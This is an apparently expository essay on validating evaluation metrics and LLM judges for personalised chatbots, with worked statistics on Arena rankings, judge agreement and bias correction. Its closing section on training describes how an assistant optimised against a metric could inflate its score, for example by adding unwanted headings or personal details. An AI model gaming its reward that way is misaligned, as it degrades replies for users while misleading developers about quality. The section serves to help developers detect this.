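If users' tastes differ enough, no single ranking of systems can be right for everyone, and a metric that reproduces the overall order will be wrong for many of them. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took the 115 people in a Chatbot Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times, ranked 20 models from each person's votes alone, and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley-Terry. They conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the overall ranking.

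There is little data for such a strong conclusion. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and the average user submitted 59 queries, so a typical user never compared most pairs. Each model appeared in about six of a user's votes. Even a user who shared the overall taste exactly would get a noisy personal ranking, and the paper's main analysis does not simulate such a user. Its confidence intervals show how precisely it measured the average correlation, and its significance tests compare that average with zero, but neither shows what correlation to expect from identical tastes.

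A rough calculation can fill the gap. Suppose every user shares the overall taste, and rank the models by their share of wins. The expected correlation between a user's win rates and the overall ones is then

expected correlation = √(V / (V + v/n))

V is the variance of the overall win rates across models, v is the average variance of a single vote's result, and n is the number of votes per model. If overall win rates are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, V is 0.03 and v is 0.22.

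| Overall win rates of the models | User with 25 votes | User with 59 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from 20% to 80% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Spread from 35% to 65% | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The average of 0.43 under Elo is well inside this range, so it is consistent with users all sharing one taste or differing moderately. The calculation ignores ties and assumes random pairings. A simulation with the real models' ratings and each user's actual pairings would be more reliable.

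The Bradley-Terry correlation of 0.04 is too low for this explanation, but it isn't good evidence of different tastes either. Elo gave a correlation of 0.43 from the same votes, which would not have happened if the votes were unrelated to the overall ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences and that Elo smooths each ranking towards the overall one. But a user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so any smoothing pulls them towards equal ratings, not towards other people's order. The Bradley-Terry correlation is more likely low because the method gives extreme strengths when each model has only a few votes. Even that should weaken the correlation without removing it, so there may also have been a problem in the fitting.

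The paper offers further evidence that users' preferences really differ. A neural network given each user's topics and writing style predicted their personal Elo ratings with 35% less error than always predicting the average user's ratings. However, the researchers tested the network on only 18 users and chose its design by its error on those same users, so it would probably be less accurate for new ones.

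Telling whether votes differ because of noise or because of taste requires more votes from each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. It adds that a single Bradley-Terry model treats every difference between users as noise around one shared ranking. Arena's overall ranking would therefore look much the same whether users had different preferences or voted inconsistently.

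### When the prompts change with the user

Users differ in what they ask and in what they like. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (*From Feelings to Metrics*, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. In a survey of 51 mostly technical volunteers, 82% said they did this.

The researchers then automated the practice for programming. They wrote four user profiles, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had an LLM rewrite standard coding problems as each user might ask them. LLM judges compared two models' answers from that user's point of view on seven qualities, such as clarity and fit with the user's work. If only one answer passed the problem's tests, it won automatically. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

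| Profile | Original problems | Personalised problems | Personalised, judges that were not competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 72% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 53% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 20% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 40% |

Personalising the problems changed which model won for the beginner. Neutral rewording had almost no effect, so something in the personal details caused the change. However, the size of the change depended on which models wrote the problems and judged the results. GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised problems and was one of three judges. Without the two judges that were also competitors, the advanced developer's preference also reversed, in favour of the smaller model. When a different model wrote the problems and GPT-5.1 did not judge, GPT-5.1 won only 40% of the beginner's comparisons.

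All these preferences come from language models that acted for invented people. To check them, six graduate students judged 32 comparisons for two of the profiles and could also call a tie. The table shows how often pairs of judges chose the same overall answer.

| Pairs of judges | Original problems (24 comparisons) | Personalised problems (8 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 94.4% | 40.0% |
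| A person and an LLM judge | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Two LLM judges | 90.9% | 100% |

On the original problems, the LLM judges were good substitutes for outside annotators, but the researchers had kept only comparisons that had shorter answers and on which their LLM judges largely agreed, which probably made the task easier. On the personalised problems, people agreed with the LLM judges no more than chance would predict (κ = −0.06), and with each other even less (κ = −0.17). The students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them. Itzhak and colleagues call these results inconclusive and say they cannot rule out a systematic bias in the judges.

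The validation therefore covers only the original problems, but the reversal depends on results from both the original and the personalised ones. The study shows that LLM judges change their verdicts when the prompt and the profile change. It is still unknown whether real beginners would switch to GPT-5.1, and single coding problems may not resemble long conversations.

### Rankings for groups of users

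*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. It also fitted separate rankings to groups of votes defined by language, language family and type of task. Models in the overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average between language families. Grok-4 was in the overall top five but ranked last of the 52 in the family that includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

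Models plausibly differ in how well they handle Arabic, but some of the paper's evidence for deep disagreement among voters is weaker than it appears. The researchers report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same two models. If every voter had the same taste but chose with some randomness, an average split of 64 to 36 would produce the same figure. Such splits are likely on Arena, which tends to pair models of similar strength.

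The better evidence is that the group rankings fit their own groups' votes much more closely than the overall ranking does. However, the researchers measured the fit on the same votes they had used to build the rankings, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 models. A ranking with nearly as many adjustable model strengths as votes will fit those votes well even if they are mostly noise. In the Italian creative writing group, four models were compared only within two separate pairs, yet the program still put all four in a single order. Random groups of votes gave less extreme ratings than language groups, which suggests that language matters if the random groups were equally small.

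Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single overall ranking with a few rankings. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking gave the winner a high enough probability. Five rankings cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. If one ranking gives model A an 80% chance of beating model B and another gives B an 80% chance, every vote between the two is covered, whoever wins. Coverage would be more informative if the researchers fixed in advance which ranking applied to each voter and tested it on new votes.

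The paper also says that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, since a gap of 50 points gives the leader only a 53% chance of winning. The standard Elo formula gives 57%. That advantage is still small, but tens of thousands of votes are enough to detect it reliably, so a close ranking is not necessarily arbitrary.

Arena's data do not identify voters. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency.

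## How to validate a metric for a personalised system

A metric that ranks systems correctly may still be useless for choosing which reply to send. Validation therefore starts with the claim that the metric has to support, and developers of personalised systems usually want to make one of three:

| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| This reply is good enough to send | Metric and people, reply by reply, counting the good replies that the metric rejects |
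| System B is better than system A | The gap between the systems in average metric score and in average human judgment |
| This user will like this reply | Metric and that user's own judgments, calculated separately for each user |

### Choosing the people, the conversations and the baselines

The claim decides whether outside annotators' judgments are enough or the developer needs the users' own.

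Before collecting thousands of judgments, a developer should also check that these people's ratings respond to the thing the metric has to measure. Narayanan did this for the two panels that rated machine-written summaries, by calculating how much of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the systems:

η² = variation between the systems' average ratings / total variation in the ratings

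The figure was 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the quality they rated, but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is no more than chance would produce. Even a metric that matched the crowdworkers' ratings perfectly could not have shown which system wrote better summaries. As the judge model grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

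For an assistant that adapts to its user, a low η² can also mean that users' tastes differ. If half the users strongly prefer system A and the other half system B, the two systems' average scores are equal although every user has a clear favourite. Calculating η² for each user separately would reveal this.

The test conversations should be a random sample of those the metric will later score. A developer who collects judgments only where the LLM judge seems unsure, or only where users complained, learns little about how the metric does on other conversations. The users should also be new to the metric, because otherwise it can score well by learning the habits of the people it is tested on. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested on new users and derived its criteria again for each split. If the metric will always have a user's past ratings when it is used, a better test is to train on each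 user's earlier ratings and predict the later ones.

Testing on new data matters even for general metrics. Mehri and colleagues describe a contest in which nine teams built dialogue metrics. The metrics performed worse on the test datasets than on the development datasets.

Four simple baselines, applied to the same conversations, show whether the metric has learned anything useful:

- **The majority baseline** always gives the most common answer.
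- **Reply length** always prefers the longer reply, or scores a reply by its number of words.
- **The user's average score** predicts that a user will rate every reply as they usually do, which exposes a metric that only knows who is generous.
- **One more human** is an outside annotator who sees the same information as the metric and guesses the user's judgment.

### How many judgments are enough

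The uncertainty in a correlation depends mainly on the number of items. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is nearly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), with both ends converted back to correlations. The two people in Zhang and Traum's study of LAPDOG agreed at 0.44 on average over 20 conversations. The table gives the interval for a single correlation of that size:

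| Items | 95% interval for r = 0.44 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00 to 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.18 to 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.32 to 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 to 0.49 |

With 20 items, the data fit both no agreement at all and very good agreement. With 200, they rule out both.

Testing a judge's accuracy requires even larger samples, because the judge's gains over the baseline are often small. If always answering "without memory" is right 55% of the time and the judge's true accuracy is 60%, a test needs about 770 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

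These figures assume independent judgments, but several judgments from one user tend to resemble each other. The sample is then worth fewer judgments than it contains:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one user's results are. If 20 users judge 15 pairs each, and the ICC for whether the metric matches the user's choice is 0.1, the 300 judgments carry only as much information as 125 independent ones. One judgment from each of 300 users would give a better estimate of the average, but no results for individual users. Even 15 judgments per user leave a margin of error of about 25 percentage points on each user's accuracy, and narrowing it to 10 points takes nearly 100 judgments from each person. Most studies can therefore show how results are spread across users but cannot reliably identify the users whom the metric serves badly.

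### Testing whether one metric beats another

Two metrics tested on the same replies share the human ratings, so their correlations with those ratings are not independent, and comparing their intervals by eye can mislead. The Williams test, which Zhang and Traum used, takes the overlap into account. Let a and b be the correlations of metrics A and B with the human ratings, and c the correlation between the two metrics. Then

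t = (a − b) × √( (n − 1)(1 + c) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4) )

K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc

With a few dozen items or more, a value of t above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose metric A correlates with users at 0.44 and metric B at 0.30:

| Replies | Correlation between the metrics | t |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6 | 2.44 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

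In the first row, the separate intervals for the two metrics overlap (0.32 to 0.55 and 0.17 to 0.42), but the test still shows a statistically significant difference. Similar metrics tend to misjudge the same unusual replies, so chance affects the gap between them less. With 20 replies, the test could not detect the same gap.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A high correlation does not say whether a developer could do without the people who supplied the ratings. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed a test for that decision, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply to ten datasets. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

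1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate how well the LLM judge matches the remaining annotators, and how well the person left out matches them.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
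4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance can change the result of the test. The recommended values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does at least as well as the person on 72, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 78. The judge is then 6 points behind, with a standard error of about 7. It wins with an allowance of 20 points (0.2) but not with 10 points (0.1). Readers therefore need to know the allowance to interpret a paper's report that the judge passed.

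On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where three experts compared conversations with chatbots. Without examples in the prompt, no model won against any of the experts. With examples, or when asked to reason first, the models still did not win against the required half of the experts.

A judge can also do well on the test merely by imitating the distribution of scores. On a set of summaries, the small model Mistral-7B did best of the six, although its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. Most of its success came from one quality, consistency, where people gave 89% of summaries a 5 and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. A comparison with the majority baseline would have revealed this.

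Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the task is to choose between options, the best possible judge under their test always gives the annotators' majority answer. That standard suits a chatbot with a fixed persona, but for an assistant that adapts to its user, a judge could get a perfect result and still be wrong about every user whose preference is in the minority.

Their variant for a single expert fits this case better. It treats one person's judgments as the standard and tests whether the LLM judge matches them better than less qualified people do. A developer could treat the user as the expert and have outside annotators guess the user's choices. But passing this test would show only that the judge predicts the user's choices better than strangers do, and strangers guess poorly, as the crowdworkers did when they predicted people's survey answers.

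### Why each new task needs its own check

A metric's result on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgments of 11 language models with human judgments on 20 datasets. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the datasets that use rating scales. The last column shows how closely one person's ratings matched the group's.

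| Dataset | GPT-4o | Best of six leading models | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| DailyDialog (everyday conversations) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| PersonaChat | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

If a developer had validated GPT-4o on DailyDialog and then used it to judge conversations with personas, its agreement with human ratings would have been two thirds lower than in validation. Human raters still agreed fairly well with each other on PersonaChat, so noise in their ratings explains only a little of the drop.

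The best model also depended on the dataset. On yes/no questions about PersonaChat, Mixtral 8x22B reached an average κ of 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.24, although GPT-4o tied for first across all the datasets with such questions. Even Mixtral's figure averages two questions with very different results. Models were also better at judging human-written text than machine-generated text, which is what developers usually need to judge.

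These models date from 2024. Current ones are much stronger, but there is no reason to expect equal progress on every task. Even the general patterns do not hold across studies. Bavaresco and colleagues found that models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, whereas the judge in Narayanan's study agreed far more with experts.

### Using a small human sample to correct a large automatic one

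Even when a judge's scores correlate strongly with people's ratings, they can favour one of two systems that people like equally. Suppose people's ratings of the two systems have the same mean and a standard deviation of one point, and the judge scores every reply from one system 0.1 points too high, perhaps because its replies are longer. The judge also makes random errors with a standard deviation of half a point, so its scores correlate with people's ratings at about 0.89. With 1,000 replies from each system, the difference would be significant in a standard test 52% of the time. If the random errors were four times as large, the correlation would fall to 0.45, but the difference would be significant only 17% of the time, because the extra noise would make the bias harder to detect.

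*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that, for ratings on short scales, the risk of a false result was highest when agreement between the LLM judge and people was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect.

The remedy is to use human judgments on a random subset to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. In its simplest form, prediction-powered inference works like this:

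estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the labelled items

Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written with the user's memories and one without. The judge picks the answer with memory in 67% of the pairs. Users also choose between the answers in a random 300 pairs, and they pick the one with memory 45% of the time, while the judge picks it 67% of the time in the same 300. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found roughly these rates. The judge's rate is 22 points too high in the sample, so the estimate of the users' rate across all the pairs is 67 − 22 = 45%.

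Here the estimate equals the average of the 300 human choices. The judge affects the estimate when the labelled sample is slightly unusual. If users had picked memory in 47% of the 300 pairs and the judge had picked it in 70%, these pairs would seem to favour memory more than the rest, so the estimate would be 67 − 23 = 44% instead of 47%.

The correction removes the bias, but it also adds noise from the judge. The human-minus-judge difference for a pair is −1, 0 or 1, and its variance is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average difference. With disagreement in 42% of pairs, that gives

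0.42 − 0.22² ≈ 0.37

The variance of the human choices alone is 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.25. With 300 labels, the standard error is √(0.37/300), or 3.5 points, for the corrected estimate and √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points, for the human labels alone, so the developer would have got a more precise estimate without the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the full formula, which adds a term for the unlabelled pairs, but with 100,000 of them that term is negligible.

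Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the labelled items + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the labelled items)

With λ = 1 this is the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. When there are many unlabelled items, the best weight is

λ = covariance of human and judge / variance of the judge

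The judge's accuracy of 57.9% and the two rates of choosing memory imply a correlation r of about 0.21 with users, which gives λ ≈ 0.22. The labels are then worth

effective labels = labels / (1 − r²)

If an automatic judge's verdicts correlate with human choices at r = 0.21, adding 100,000 of them to the 300 human labels gives about as much information as collecting 13 more human labels. With a correlation of 0.7, the combined data would be as informative as nearly 600 human labels.

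That second figure is close to the most any judge could achieve with single choices from these users. Based on their repeat choices, the noise ceiling for clear preferences is at most 85% accuracy, or a correlation of about 0.7 when both answers are about equally popular. The model trained on users' choices was right 72.8% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly, its correlation would be about 0.45 and 300 labels would be worth about 375.

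Arawjo recommends this kind of correction when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, at which point adding the judge's scores is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. Arawjo considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use, so GPT-5.2 (0.04) is far too weak a judge of memory use, and the trained model (about 0.2) is borderline. The method assumes that the labelled items are a random sample, and Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a different correction beats human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough.

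When developers compare systems, each system needs its own human labels. Some corrections use the judge's error rates, which tempts developers to measure these once and reuse them. In the example, the judge picks memory in 78% of the pairs where users did and in 58% of the pairs where they did not. The correction is

users' rate = (judge's rate − 58%) / (78% − 58%)

which gives (67 − 58)/20 = 45%. Now suppose a second assistant, whose users also prefer memory 45% of the time, mentions memories more subtly, so the judge wrongly picks memory in only 53% of the pairs instead of 58%. Its overall rate becomes 64%, and the old correction turns this into an estimate of 31%. A change of five points in one error rate has caused an error of 14 points, because the correction divides by a small number.

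In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two LLM judges mark biology answers from two language models. Both judges were much better at recognising correct answers from one model than from the other. Correcting both models' scores with the judges' error rates on just one of them produced a confident result that the better model was worse. In a personalised system, the judges' error rates may also differ between groups of users. If they do, a correction that is right on average will be wrong for each group.

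### What agreement justifies

The evidence a metric needs depends on the harm its mistakes can do:

| Use | What validation has to show |
|---|---|
| Catching broken replies | The metric finds most known faults and rejects few good replies |
| Screening candidates | The system that people like best almost always survives the cut |
| Comparing systems | The difference is clear after correction with human labels for each system |
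| Replacing users | The metric matches users' own choices nearly as well as their consistency allows, and does so for most users |
| Training against the metric | Users still prefer the replies after training has changed them |

A metric for catching broken replies doesn't need to match people's tastes closely. A checker for contradictions with the persona, for example, can be useful even if its scores are unrelated to how much people enjoy the conversation, as long as someone reads the replies it flags. A metric for screening candidate systems can also be useful if it correlates only modestly with human preferences, since people make the final choice. The main risk is discarding the best candidate early, so a developer should occasionally send a few rejected systems to human judges.

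Comparing systems requires human labels for each one, however high the item-level agreement, because averaging does not remove a bias towards one system.

A metric that replaces users has to meet a much higher standard, because nobody will be left to notice its mistakes. Matching outside annotators is not enough, and neither is a good average across users. A metric could be right 75% of the time overall because it is right 90% of the time for three quarters of users and 30% of the time for the rest, who would be better served by the opposite of what it recommends.

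### Why training needs the strictest check

Unlike the metric's other uses, training changes the replies to raise their score, so the system moves towards replies that the metric overrates. Agreement with human preferences measured before training applies only to the kinds of reply in the validation sample.

Suppose a user's liking for a reply depends on the number k of personal details it mentions, as k − k²/4, while the metric simply counts the details:

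| Details mentioned | Metric | User's liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | −3 |

If the validation sample contains only replies with zero, one or two details, in equal numbers, the metric has a correlation of 0.96 with how much the user likes the replies. Training the assistant to maximise the metric then leads it to include six details, and the user likes these replies less than a reply with none. The validation was accurate for replies with up to two details, but it didn't cover the replies that training produced.

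Real systems show signs of the same problem. LAPDOG learned to choose stories that raised its overlap scores, but raters did not prefer its replies to those of the model without stories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has not yet tested training against its reward model, and calls this an important next step. The model's largest weight is for headings, and more headings never lower the predicted odds of winning. An assistant trained against it could therefore raise its score by adding headings that no user wants.

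To find out whether a metric is safe to train against, a developer has to train a system on it, stop at intervals, and ask users to compare the system's new replies with those from before training. Held-out accuracy is not enough to show this. If the metric's score keeps rising while users' preference for the new replies levels off or falls, training should stop. The developer can then update the metric with new human choices on the latest replies before resuming training. The users who make these comparisons should be different from those whose choices trained the metric.

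### What a paper should report

Statistics of any kind are still rare in this field. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any. A paper that validates a metric for a personalised system should include at least:

- the use the metric is meant for, and whether the system keeps to a persona or adapts to its user
- who judged the replies, the instructions they received, and whether the system had personalised the replies for them
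- how the researchers chose the conversations, and how many judgments they excluded or counted as ties
- agreement with a 95% interval that allows for several judgments from one user
- results for the four baselines on the same items
- the spread of results across users, with the number of judgments behind each user's figure
- repeat judgments from the same people some days later, and the ceiling they imply
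- average human and metric scores for each system, with the metric's error rates for each
- the exact version and prompt of any LLM judge, since a company can change or withdraw the model
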